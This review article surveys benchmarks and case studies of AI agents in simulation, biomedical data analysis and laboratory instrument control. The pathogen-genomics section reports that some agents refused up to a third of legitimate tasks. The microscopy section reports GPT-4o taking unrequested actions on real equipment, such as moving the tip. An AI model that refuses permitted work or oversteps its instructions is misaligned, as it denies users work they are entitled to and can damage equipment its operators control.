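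Crystal stiffness was the hardest task. The interface raised DeepSeek's score from 0.18 to 0.40, probably in part by preventing the sign error. Claude didn't make that error, and the interface didn't help it; it scored 0.62 without the interface and 0.59 with it. In one part of the benchmark, scores for the same task varied by about 0.15 between repeated runs, so small differences mean little.

*LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on calculations with several stages. Calculating a density of states, for example, usually takes one run to find the electron density and a second that reads the saved result. Language models can often write either input file correctly, but they omit a stage, use a setting that doesn't exist or point the second run at the wrong file. Experienced people also have trouble with these calculations. In one large database project that the paper cites,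 67.4% of automated workflows finished on the first attempt.

LatticeMind first writes a "workflow contract", which lists the stages, the files each stage must read or produce, and the checks that must pass. Deterministic code then tests the generated files against the contract and the simulator's rules before any calculation starts. With this system, three fairly small models reproduced every reference value on 44 cases in RESCU, a density functional theory (DFT) program, and 119 of the 132 runs needed no repair. On a subset, a version that fixed errors only after a failed run reached 71%.

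Several of the researchers work for Nanoacademic Technologies, the company behind RESCU. The same team also wrote the rules and chose the cases, so a perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The system also reproduced all 19 cases the team tried in VASP, a different and much more widely used program. The checks should prevent a lot of wasted computing because they find broken links between files early. They might not catch the metallic Cr₂O₃, because its input files can be complete and correctly linked.

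### Excited states in quantum chemistry

Standard DFT does badly on some problems, such as certain excited states of molecules. For these, chemists use multireference methods, which treat several arrangements of the electrons at once. Treating all the electrons this way would take too much computation, so the chemist selects an active space, which contains the electrons and orbitals that matter most. An active space that is too small misses important effects, and one that is too large makes the calculation impossible. During the calculation, the program can also replace an orbital the chemist chose with a different one, then converge normally to the wrong state.

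*Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?* (Lee and Rondinelli, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 could use a program called ORCA to reproduce 558 published transition energies for 84 molecules. A transition energy is the energy a molecule needs to jump from its lowest state to a particular excited state. In the first condition, the agent had the ORCA manual and a database of earlier calculations. In the second, it also had a "decision ladder", a list of written rules for recognising and correcting common problems. In the third, it had the full published protocols.

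| Type of transition | Published values | Manual and database | With decision ladder | With full protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single excitation | 356 | 124 | 165 | 266 |
| Double excitation (two electrons move) | 30 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| Rydberg (the electron moves to a very spread-out orbital) | 124 | 6 | 57 | 61 |
| Transition-metal compounds | 48 | 9 | 10 | 32 |
| All | 558 | 139 (24.9%) | 246 (44.1%) | 378 (67.7%) |

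The numbers count transitions that the researchers could confidently match to a published one. The ladder helped most where it contained a specific procedure. For Rydberg states, the procedure is to measure how spread out the orbitals are and add the diffuse ones to the active space, which the agent rarely did unprompted. For transition metals, the rules hardly helped.

Some of the gain may come from the agent running more calculations, 576 with the ladder and 131 without. The ladder also did not make individual answers more accurate. On the 109 transitions the agent identified in both conditions, the average error was 0.27 eV with the ladder and 0.24 eV without. The worst result, for the molecule cyclopentadienone, was off by almost 3.8 eV both times.

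With the full protocols, the average error fell to 0.023 eV, so the agent could operate ORCA well once someone had made the chemical decisions. Much of the remaining error arose because ORCA and the program used for the published values weight excited states differently by default. The ladder included this difference, but the agent often overlooked it. The average error was 0.045 eV where the weights differed and 0.008 eV where the agent corrected them. A tool that set the weights automatically would have avoided the problem, which is a fair argument for putting some expertise into code as well as instructions.

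### Fluid dynamics

OpenFOAM is an open-source program for simulating fluids, such as air flowing around a car. The user divides the space into a mesh of small cells and describes the fluid, the boundaries and the solver in text files, a format that suits coding agents well.

A short prompt can make a large difference to a weaker model. In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to find a similar OpenFOAM tutorial, copy it, change as little as possible and use the error logs for repairs. With MiniMax-M2.1, the prompt raised the number of completed simulations from four of nine to all nine. On four harder cases, where the agent had to build a mesh around an obstacle, MiniMax produced one usable mesh even with the prompt. GPT-5.2 completed all four with or without the prompt, though its first meshes tended to be better with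 it. The sample is small, with one attempt per case for each agent.

A simulation can finish and still be useless. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored runs on whether they finished, whether the numbers were stable and well behaved, and whether the quantities the user had requested, such as drag, agreed with a reference. A run was acceptable only if it passed all three checks.

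A general coding agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash finished simulations for 49 of 63 tasks, and 23 of them were acceptable. With written skills for fluid dynamics, it finished 51, and 31 were acceptable. Counting only completed runs would have hidden most of this benefit. When the agent could also diagnose and repair the stage that had failed, it finished all 63, and 35 were acceptable.

One repair shows a risk of copying tutorials. The task required 500 iterations, but the solver stopped normally after 145 because the files contained a stopping rule left over from the tutorial. The agent noticed the conflict even without the repair procedure, but it removed the rule and reran the case only when it had the procedure. The new result passed every check.

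A harder set of 100 tasks included supersonic jets, pumps and collapsing bubbles. EasyFoam finished 72, but only 6 were acceptable, and three earlier fluid dynamics agents had no acceptable runs. In 51 cases, EasyFoam's numbers were stable and it extracted the requested measurements, but at least one measurement was wrong. Domain skills help with fluid dynamics, but they weren't enough for most of these tasks, at least with a fairly cheap model.

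Engineers can make fewer difficult decisions by reusing the ones they have already made. In *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 work with engineers to set up simulations of fuel injectors. The engineers closely checked the mesh and boundary labels for the first three designs, because a run can finish even when the geometry or physical assumptions are wrong. The agent then turned the procedure into scripts and ran 137 more designs. Four other models later used the same files to run one design each, and all succeeded, at an estimated cost of $0.12 to $2.31. In effect, the engineers and the agent had built a small domain interface for one kind of injector, which took much less judgement to operate.

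### Physics calculations with general tools

Agents do far better on calculations in theoretical physics, even without tools made for the field. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Most adapt a known calculation to a new case, and a program can check every answer.

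GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of about $2.30. It had web search and a general computer, in the sense used earlier, which was a small virtual machine with two processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory where it could write and run scripts for numerical and symbolic work. Without web search it still solved 46, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 in both conditions. Because many of the problems depend on formulas from research papers, Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the literature. In several cases they first marked Astra wrong, then found that the error was in the expert's solution.

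At least one problem, about air or water flowing over a flat plate, requires a simulation. The expected method is to solve the equations of fluid flow numerically and measure the structures that form. Astra answered it correctly with web access, although it may have used another method. This is some evidence that strong models can write their own simulators for small enough problems.

The gap between 49 out of 50 and MDGYM's 4% doesn't show that simulation is the harder subject, because GPT-6 Astra is much newer than the models in MDGYM and had a time limit of eight hours for most problems. The tasks also differ in a way that probably matters. In TheoPhysEval, the problem specifies what to calculate, and an agent that writes its own short program can see every assumption in it. An agent using GROMACS or Quantum ESPRESSO relies on thousands of assumptions made by other people, along with file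 formats and defaults that the model may know only partly.

Other physics problems are harder for models. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the conditions of published theoretical results and asked five models to work out the consequences. Without tools, the models solved 19% to 74% of these problems. Four of them solved more with tools, but they still made conceptual errors and left gaps in their arguments.

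## Analysing biomedical data on a general computer

Biomedical data analysis provides the best evidence that a general model needs little domain tooling. Most of the field's standard software is free and runs from a command line, and volunteers have packaged thousands of programs so that each can be installed with a single command. An agent with a shell can use these programs much as a bioinformatician does.

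Suppose a laboratory has knocked out (disabled) one gene in a group of cells, and the agent has to work out which. The data are RNA sequencing reads, millions of short strings copied from the RNA in the cells. The agent can use existing programs to match the reads to a reference genome and count them for each gene. It then has to normalise the counts, because one sample may have produced more reads than another, and compare the altered cells with normal ones. The gene with the largest change may be the wrong answer, since disabling one gene changes the activity of others, and some knockouts spoil the protein but leave much of the RNA in place. The agent also has to choose the reference genome, the normalisation method and the threshold above which a difference counts as real.

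### BioMysteryBench

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes BioMysteryBench, a set of 99 questions written by domain experts. Some are about which organ a set of cells came from, or which virus had infected a patient. The answers come from known facts about the samples, such as the result of a laboratory test that had already identified the virus, so they don't depend on one researcher's interpretation. Each expert also had to submit a notebook showing that the signal was in the data.

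Claude worked in a container, an isolated computing environment, with a minimal set of standard bioinformatics tools. It could install more packages and download reference genomes and other data from public databases such as NCBI and Ensembl. Only the final answer counted, so Claude could use any method.

Up to five experts tried each question from scratch. Between them, they solved 76 questions and left 23 unsolved. Claude Opus 4.6 made five attempts at every question and averaged 77.4% on the questions the experts had solved and 23.5% on the rest. The stronger Claude Mythos Preview reached 30% on the unsolved questions.

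Anthropic concludes that current models perform on a par with human experts and are ahead on some tasks. The harder set exaggerates that lead because it contains only questions the experts got wrong, so their score on it is zero by definition. Still, the experts were specialists working on real data, and a model that solves any of the problems they couldn't is doing more than applying a familiar method.

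People built nearly everything Claude used, including the read-alignment programs and the databases of gene locations. BioMysteryBench therefore tests a model on a general computer, and its scores don't show what Claude could do with its weights alone. Anthropic didn't run a version of the benchmark with a domain interface, so nobody knows whether one would have raised the 77.4% score.

Laurent and colleagues found that tools, probably code execution, greatly improved models' answers to questions about DNA sequences and evened out the differences between models. A short script can easily calculate the share of G and C bases in a sequence, for example, while a model reading the letters is prone to error. But the same models did very poorly when they had to fetch the sequence themselves. Laurent and colleagues recommend dedicated tools for sequence work because one wrong letter can ruin a design.

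### Answers that don't repeat

A researcher with a real problem has no answer key, so it matters whether an agent is consistently right. Anthropic had Mythos Preview analyse the earlier models' consistency. Of the human-solvable problems that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% on at least four of five attempts and 9% on only one or two. On the harder set, both figures were 44%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was even less reliable on the harder set, where it solved 56% of such problems only once or twice, up from 9% on the human-solvable set.

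These percentages come from very few problems. Together with the average of 23.5%, they imply that Opus 4.6 solved nine of the 23 harder problems at least once, four of them reliably and four only once or twice. The four reliable solutions are more impressive, since up to five experts had failed on each problem. Answers to the four problems solved only once or twice would be hard to use, because the wrong answers would outnumber the right ones and might look just as convincing.

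When Opus 4.6 was unsure, it often tried several methods and chose the answer they converged on. This is good practice for human analysts too, although methods that share a bad reference genome can all produce the same error. In other cases, it used recalled information about genes and cell types where an expert would have needed to combine several databases or run a meta-analysis.

### Analysis or memory

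A model can also answer correctly from memory, without analysing the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested for this with 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell datasets, taken from the BAISBench benchmark. Three Claude models averaged 95% correct with the data and 83% with only the question and some background.

Zhang and Li then made three edited versions of the data files. In one, they shuffled the cells and renamed identifiers, which did not affect the answer. In another, they removed the evidence, for instance by deleting the gene in question. In the third, they reversed the evidence, for instance by moving a gene's activity to a different type of cell, so that the data supported another option. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had the intended effect.

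The harmless edits made no difference beyond the normal variation between runs. Without the evidence, the Claude models still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 wasn't in the dataset and chose it anyway as the only option left. When the evidence supported the opposite answer, the models followed it in only 61% of runs.

Zhang and Li call a correct answer evidence-grounded if the agent also switches its answer when the evidence is reversed and, when the evidence is removed, either changes its answer or warns that the data can't settle the question. By this standard, the Claude models' score fell from 95% to 41%. The test is demanding, because a scientist might reasonably distrust a file that contradicts well-established biology, and an agent can answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating options. But most runs that kept the old answer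 after a reversal never mentioned a conflict.

The agents could do the analysis. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. A general computer was therefore enough for these analyses, but the agents' prior knowledge often kept them from following the data. This should worry researchers, because they often run experiments to find surprising results, and an agent that reports what textbooks would predict could miss them.

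Questions are harder when the model can rely less on memory. Zhang and Li also used four synthetic problems from GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, the model gets a messy dataset and has to choose the analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 42% and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 17%. Every reported number had to be close to the true value, so a single mistake in a long analysis was enough to fail.

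### Single questions and whole studies

Genentech and Roche released a similar benchmark, CompBioBench, at about the same time as BioMysteryBench. Genentech's *CompBioBench v1 Leaderboard* describes 100 tasks in genomics, human genetics, single-cell analysis and related fields. The data are either synthetic or real with scrambled or missing labels, so each task has one correct answer, which is harder to look up. Opus 4.6 scored 81% overall and 69% on the hardest tasks. This supports the BioMysteryBench result with questions from a company that doesn't sell the model. The benchmark's accompanying paper, *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* (Nair and colleagues, 2026), limits its claim to the kind of problem named in its title, and most research problems are neither well scoped nor easy to verify.

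Analysing a whole study is much harder than answering a single question. In *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Edison Scientific gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies, averaging 67 gigabytes per study. The agents had to reproduce 138 of the studies' results, such as tables of genes whose activity had changed. A result passed if it was close enough to the published one to keep its main scientific meaning, based on a cutoff the researchers set with help from domain experts.

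GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of 13 models, at 48%, and Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 were within two percentage points of it. Claude Opus 5 scored 41%, partly because it put some results in the wrong format. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the most expensive cost $525.

Average scores fell from 37% on studies with less than 50 gigabytes of data to 10% on those with more than 100. Koch and colleagues suggest that large datasets and long chains of analysis give early errors more time to accumulate. That can't be the full explanation, because the agents passed only 30% of the results that come directly from raw data, compared with 44% of those one step later. Processing raw sequencing files seems to be difficult in itself. The weakest attempts were especially likely to stop early or repeat a failing command.

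BixBench3 also gave its agents more than a general computer. Each prompt named the programs, settings and filtering rules to use, because a valid alternative method could have produced a different table and been marked wrong. These instructions partly serve the purpose of a skill. The best agents still failed on about half of the results, so knowing which method to use was often not enough.

### Choosing a method

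When a task doesn't specify the method, choosing a poor one is a common cause of failure. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Pathogen Genomic Surveillance* describes 100 tasks based on the work of public health laboratories, which sequence samples from patients or wastewater to track infections. The agent might have to identify a pathogen, look for drug resistance or decide whether anything in a sample is unusual.

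Across about 4,800 runs, 16 combinations of model and scaffold passed between 14% and 50% of the tasks. The agents usually found reasonable tools but then used the wrong reference sequence, threshold or normalisation, or misread the result. They did worst at detecting anomalies, passing 20% of those tasks. A few reads from an unexpected virus can mean contamination or an early case, and software can't distinguish the two unless someone decides how much evidence is enough. Some agents also refused up to a third of the tasks, so their scores may partly reflect safety rules.

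Errors of interpretation can be harder to prevent with a tool than a wrong threshold, which a default setting would fix. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*, agents had to recover scientific conclusions from raw or nearly raw data with no prescribed method, and the best systems passed 25.4% of runs. Some tasks involved tumour cells physically joined to immune cells. LatchBio reports that agents correctly found the genes that were more active in the tumour cells, but then treated this as evidence that one cell was acting on the other. Fixing this mistake requires a better argument from the data to the conclusion.

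*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of science. Its 90 tasks come from papers in Nature journals that reported the best result so far on a prediction problem. The agent gets the data and has four hours, without web search, to find its own method. Wang and colleagues measure the relative gap g = (m − s)/|s|, where m is the agent's score and s the published one, and reverse the sign if lower scores are better. An agent matches the paper if g is at least 0 and clearly surpasses it if g is above 0.1.

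Claude Opus 4.7 matched the published result on 47.8% of tasks and surpassed it on 17.8%, the best of 12 models. The typical agent matched 60.0% of tasks in relational reasoning, about 36% in the study of cells, 18.2% in molecular design and 17.9% in biomedical modelling. The relational reasoning figure is weak evidence about that field because it represents only three of five tasks. The biomedical modelling figure is based on 14 tasks.

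Wang and colleagues attribute 45.1% of the failures to a poor choice of method and 24.4% to a lack of time or computing power. Misunderstanding the task was rare. Many of the successes came from turning a scientific problem into an ordinary prediction problem and training a standard model on it.

Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and told it to reproduce their methods. It came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the papers, when it was told only to get a good score, it had matched or beaten the result on 33. The instructions differed, but access to the method clearly didn't remove the main obstacles. Four hours on one graphics processor may be too little to repeat what a research group did over months.

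### Biomni's ready-made collection

Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford and several partner institutions, takes the opposite approach. Its developers assembled the tools in advance so that the agent wouldn't need to find them during each task. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Biomni*, the collection contains 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Broad Institute's *A General-Purpose Biomedical AI Agent* reports that the developers chose what to include by having an "action discovery agent" search tens of thousands of publications in 25 fields for the tools, databases and procedures that biologists use.

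*Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fragmented workflows and a shortage of experts leave much biomedical data unused. Jure Leskovec, who leads the Stanford group that developed Biomni, says in a Stanford University announcement (2026) that the hurdle in biomedical science is "mechanics", the slow work of reading papers, combining datasets and writing code. In Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries*, he compares an agent without tools to a carpenter who can only talk.

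Unlike a model that has only its weights, an agent with a shell can use general software tools and install more when it needs them. Biomni also has general tools, because it works by writing and running Python code. It selects relevant tools from its collection, makes a plan, and writes programs that can combine those tools with ordinary packages. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that a separate copy of the model, originally Claude Sonnet 4, checks each intermediate result and sends the agent back if it has skipped a step or made something up.

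Biomni scored 74.4% on the database questions in LAB-Bench, the 2024 forerunner of LABBench2, and 81.9% on its sequence questions, about level with or slightly above human experts. It also beat Claude Sonnet 4, both alone and with access to research papers, but neither comparison was with a modern coding agent. On VirBench, the virus database test, Biomni's many tools added little until it also had gget virus. Many researchers evidently still find it useful, since Technology Networks' *AI Co-Scientist Created To Accelerate Biomedical Research* reports that more than 10,000 laboratories use a prototype.

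### Biomni against general agents

*BioDyad* (Du, Al Ghiffari and colleagues, 2026) compared Biomni with general agents on the same underlying models. It used BioXArena, a benchmark of 76 tasks in which an agent trains a program to predict something from biomedical data, such as how strongly a drug binds to a protein. Each agent had two hours and no internet access. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a failed task counts as 0.

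The plain scaffold in the table is BioXArena's own. MLEvolve is a general machine-learning agent that searches through many candidate programs. BioDyad, which the researchers built themselves, adds Biomni's data and tools to this kind of search.

| Underlying model | Plain scaffold | Biomni | MLEvolve | BioDyad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.685 | 0.605 | 0.715 | 0.738 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.601 | 0.609 | 0.662 | 0.705 |
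| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.396 | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.701 |

Biomni raised DeepSeek's score a great deal and made almost no difference to GLM's. As with gget virus, stronger models gained less, but here one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored lower with the tool than without it. Scores with Biomni barely depended on the model.

The handicap probably comes more from Biomni's scaffold than from its tools. Du and colleagues repeated 18 of the tasks three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Biomni again scored lower than the plain scaffold (0.647 to 0.699), but it also completed fewer tasks (88.9% to 94.4%). Dividing each score by its completion rate gives about 0.73 for Biomni and 0.74 for the plain scaffold, so Biomni's predictions were nearly as good when it finished a task. The large biomedical toolset still gave a strong model no visible advantage in these tests.

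Two other studies also found little difference between Biomni and general agents. Zhang and Li ran Biomni and the coding agent Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 5, and both answered all 18 single-cell questions correctly. The questions were too easy to separate them, and neither agent could use anything beyond the supplied files. *Agentomics* ranks agents against solutions by human experts. On average, Biomni placed ahead of about 30% of the human solutions in protein engineering and 33% in drug discovery, while AIDE, a general machine-learning agent, placed ahead of 36% and 31%. With 15 tasks in total, those gaps are well within the margin of error. Biomni was more dependable, producing predictions in every run, while AIDE failed in about a fifth to a quarter of its runs.

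In February 2026, Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) reported that the company's product, Biomni Lab, had beaten both general and specialised agents on two benchmarks, one of which was the company's own BiomniBench. *BiomniBench* (Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this benchmark grades the whole record of an agent's work because a correct answer can come from memory or a lucky mistake, and a sound analysis can differ from the reference. By May, however, the best published result on BiomniBench came from a general coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, which scored 73.3 out of 100 according to Scripps AI Enablement. Phylo has an interest in its own product, and a fair comparison would need both agents to run on the same model.

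The best recent evidence for specialised scaffolds comes from *BioMedArena* (2026), a toolkit for building biomedical research agents. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9% on the original BixBench, a set of short data-analysis tasks, compared with the best published score of 80.5%, by GPT-5.5. Part of the gap could come from the difference in models, but GPT-5.5 is newer, so the scaffold probably helped.

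Du and colleagues also tested a general agent, MLEvolve with GPT-5.4, on 16 tasks with and without Biomni's resources. Its average score fell from 0.718 to 0.697 when it could search the biomedical data and tools. It improved at predicting diseases and traits but got worse at chemistry. BioDyad had the same resources, but it also kept a record of what had worked and gave each new program a quick trial before a full run. It scored 0.763.

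The individual cases show why the trials matter. In one task, the agent had to predict how cells respond to drugs it knew only by name. Adding a database of what each drug does in the body raised the correlation between predictions and measurements from 0.102 to 0.115, a small gain that the agent couldn't have got from the original files. In another task, extra chemical features made the program crash, and the error showed up in the trial run within about a second. In a third, the added data caused no errors but didn't improve the predictions, so the time spent on it was wasted.

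## Operating laboratory instruments

A laboratory instrument that goes wrong may already have used up the sample or damaged itself, whereas an agent whose program crashes during data analysis still has the original file and can try again. An instrument's results can also depend on things no computer records, such as whether somebody left the lid on a plate.

### What one protein measurement involves

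The BCA assay is a routine way to measure how much protein a sample contains. A chemist mixes the sample with a reagent that turns purple when protein is present, warms the mixture for about half an hour and measures how much light it absorbs. In an automated laboratory, a liquid handler (a robot that pipettes small volumes) does the mixing in a 96-well plate. A robotic arm carries the plate, and a plate reader measures the light absorbed.

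Laboratory instruments often come from different manufacturers, and each has its own control program. One may accept Python commands, while another only runs protocols drawn in a graphical editor on the computer next to it. A specialist then has to write code to connect them. Anthropic estimates that this typically takes weeks or months.

The purple colour keeps deepening slowly after the warming period, so a plate that waits ten minutes for the arm will give higher readings than one that goes straight to the reader. A language model that needs several seconds to choose each action is fast enough for this task, but it can't steady a laser that needs correcting every few microseconds.

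A bad command can also do physical harm, for instance by driving a robotic arm into a plate reader. Which movements are safe depends on how each bench is laid out, so the manufacturer's documentation can't fully specify them.

Some faults never appear in a log. If a pipette tip is loose, the liquid handler may record dispensing 25 microlitres when only 15 reached the well. The plate reader then measures the well correctly, and the agent receives a believable but wrong concentration. Someone beside the machine might notice the drip. Robots in some laboratories now work around the clock, on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, but still need people to repair them, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests.

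### Coscientist and the liquid handler

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight, Kline and Gomes, 2023) describes Coscientist, an early test of whether a general model could run laboratory instruments. GPT-4 did the planning and could search the web, run Python, consult hardware documentation and send code to the instruments.

The agent began with simple tasks, such as colouring every other row of a plate, for which it wrote a working protocol for an Opentrons liquid handler. The researchers then asked it to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. It looked up suitable conditions, chose among the reagents on hand, calculated the volumes and wrote the protocol. It got the name of a command for the heating and shaking module wrong, then read the documentation and corrected it. Analysis of the mixtures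 found both products.

People still moved the plates between machines by hand. The Opentrons robot was also an easy case, because its maker had designed it for users who program in Python and documented the commands. Coscientist therefore showed that GPT-4 could use a good instrument interface, but most laboratory equipment in 2023 didn't have one.

### A hundred tasks on an atomic force microscope

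An atomic force microscope is harder to operate. It scans a surface with a very sharp tip at the end of a flexible strip called a cantilever. A laser beam reflected off the cantilever shows how far it bends. A feedback loop raises or lowers the tip to keep the force steady. The recorded movements form an image that can show steps a single atom high. Pressing too hard can ruin the tip or the sample.

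Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) connected four general models to a microscope through a system called AILA, described in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*. They set 100 tasks, 69 of which required more than one tool. Every task ran on the real instrument, whereas a later benchmark, Corral, simulates its microscope.

The researchers supplied much of the interface, including a Python layer that controls the microscope through the manufacturer's protocols, searchable documentation with code examples, and tools for improving images and measuring features such as friction and roughness. The model wrote a short script for each stage of an experiment, and AILA ran it. A planner passed each job to either a microscope agent or a data agent.

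GPT-4o did best overall, failing about 29% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61% for Llama 3.3 and 67% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The figure for GPT-4o is uncertain because Mandal and colleagues also give its success rate as 65%, which implies a 35% failure rate. GPT-4o succeeded on 88.3% of attempts at tasks that needed only the microscope's documentation, 33.3% at those that needed only image analysis and 23.3% at those that needed both. When given documentation and a programming layer, it was evidently better at operating the microscope than at interpreting the images.

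The models failed in different ways. GPT-4o failed mostly by writing faulty code, even though it had the documentation and up to 20 attempts to fix each error. More than half of Claude's failures came from handing a job to the wrong one of AILA's two agents. This was a surprise because Claude had done better than the other models on written questions about materials, but knowing the subject was evidently not enough to run the experiment.

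AILA's multi-agent design does not seem to explain Claude's low score, even though Claude handed jobs to the wrong agent. The researchers checked this on ten of the tasks by giving a single agent all the tools, which removed the need for handoffs. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 70% to 58%, and the other models' results hardly changed. They also ran Claude through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of passing messages, instead of AILA's usual framework, and got similar results.

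GPT-4o sometimes did more than it was told to do. When instructed only to change the cantilever, it also moved the tip, which could have damaged it. In another run, it took an image and calculated the friction as instructed, then carried on with unrequested steps. Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and suspect that the models were acting from memory instead of following the instructions. An unrequested step in data analysis usually wastes some computing time, but here it could break the equipment.

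As a precaution, the researchers withheld the documentation for critical operations, such as aligning the laser and calibrating the scanner, and left those operations to trained people. They also stopped the agent from installing software, which removes one of the main advantages of a general computer. Withholding a manual is a fairly weak safeguard, though, because a model may remember a command from its training or guess it from similar ones.

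AILA did well on some longer experiments that usually need an expert. In one, it tuned the three settings that control how strongly the feedback loop reacts to an error's present size, its accumulated size and its rate of change. When these are set correctly, the forward and backward scans of a line give nearly the same profile. The similarity between the two profiles, where 1 is a perfect match, started between 0.39 and 0.77 and rose above 0.81 after 15 rounds of three images. The success depended at least as much on a genetic algorithm as on GPT-4o, because the algorithm searched for the settings by repeatedly varying and recombining the best ones so far.

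In another experiment, GPT-4o raised the force setting in six steps, took an image at each, calculated the friction and plotted the results with a script it had written. It was more reliable when the prompt was longer and more detailed.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would surely score higher. But a high score might not carry over to other work. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) raises this risk for microscopy agents facing unseen tasks.

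### How the Model Hardware Standard works

The programming layer in AILA controls one kind of microscope, and a laboratory with ten kinds of instrument would need ten such layers. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is an attempt to give these layers a common form. Anthropic initially developed it with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology research centre, and opened a research preview to selected laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. Fortune (2026) describes MHS as Anthropic's first move into "physical AI". Any model can use the standard, not only Claude.

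For an agent to use a heated shaker, which warms a plate while shaking it, a laboratory first needs an MHS driver. This program translates between the computer and the device. It reduces the shaker's functions to simple commands that read a value, such as the current temperature, or write one, such as a new target temperature. It also describes the shaker in a standard format so that agents and other devices on the network can find it.

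The user then adds tags, which are plain-language notes about things the code doesn't show. Anthropic's example is the weight of a robotic arm, which an agent needs to know to move the arm safely. For the shaker, a user might warn that a full plate works loose at high speed. Users can write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about their equipment. Much of this information used to exist only in paper manuals or in the heads of experienced staff, and an interview will miss anything people forget to mention.

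The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce. An agent that has never used this shaker can start operating it after reading the file.

The agent can send its commands through MCP, a command line or code files. The first two suit an agent that makes one decision at a time. A code file can combine commands for several devices, so the shaker could stop and the arm could collect the plate without the agent reasoning between the two steps.

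MHS's enforced limits are an important difference from AILA. According to *Holding the Light* (2026), by QuEra, a quantum computing company that tested MHS, the standard applies a device's limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, whatever the model does. An interlock blocks an action unless a condition is met, such as a door being closed. If the shaker's limit is 60 °C, a request for 90 °C will fail even if the agent has misread its instructions.

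But a limit can't stop an unwanted action within the permitted range. It might well have allowed GPT-4o's unrequested tip movement, since moving the tip is a normal part of using the microscope. And if the user enters 600 °C as the limit by mistake, the system will enforce that limit.

MHS contains very little science compared with gget virus or MolClaw. An agent can learn from it how to set a temperature but not which temperature an assay requires, so the agent has to know that already or find it out. Anthropic reports that the standard reduces integration time from weeks or months to hours or minutes. It also acknowledges that many developers already use Claude Code with individual instruments, so an agent on a general computer can control some instruments without MHS. The standard probably helps most where several devices have to work together. Agents cannot use MHS with devices that have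 no programming interface until the manufacturers add one.

### Recovering a quantum computer's laser

The most detailed results come from QuEra, whose quantum computers use lasers to control individual atoms. The lasers must keep to very precise frequencies. Vibration and changes in temperature and air pressure constantly disturb these frequencies, and layers of feedback correct them. When the feedback fails, the laser loses its "lock" and the computer stops until someone restores the lock. In the past, an expert sometimes had to drive to the laboratory in the middle of the night to do this.

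The laser can run stably at several frequencies, called modes. A strong disturbance can push it into the wrong mode, where the feedback holds it steady and it appears to be locked. Similarly, the chromium oxide calculation converged normally but wrongly described a metal. To restore the correct mode, the operator has to move a coarse control far enough to leave the wrong one, ease it back until the laser locks to the right one, and then check the wavelength against an absolute reference.

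According to QuEra's announcement (2026), four specialists had spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script for the laser. The script handled only the failures they had thought to list. The company then gave Claude the problem, along with MHS and a test system containing about $700,000 of equipment. Claude proposed a recovery procedure, tried it on the laser, read the instruments and revised its code, often overnight.

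In the final tests, the team disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each, without telling the program what had happened. The program restored the correct frequency in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%). Most recoveries took under six seconds, and the hardest took 10 to 14 seconds. A human expert takes five to ten minutes. The program correctly reported all five failures, which QuEra traces to a single condition of the test equipment. During the pilot, the laser also jumped to another mode 43 times on its own, and the program recovered it every time.

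The result is impressive, but the improvement over the earlier script is unknown because neither of QuEra's accounts gives that script's success rate. The saving in labour is also unclear. QuEra's engineers set the limits, reviewed every step and decided what would count as proof. A laser specialist stopped the agent more than once when it was about to pursue something that looked right but wasn't. The pilot took weeks to set up, as the hand-written script had. The tests took place on one system, and QuEra hadn't yet extended the agent's use to its working machines.

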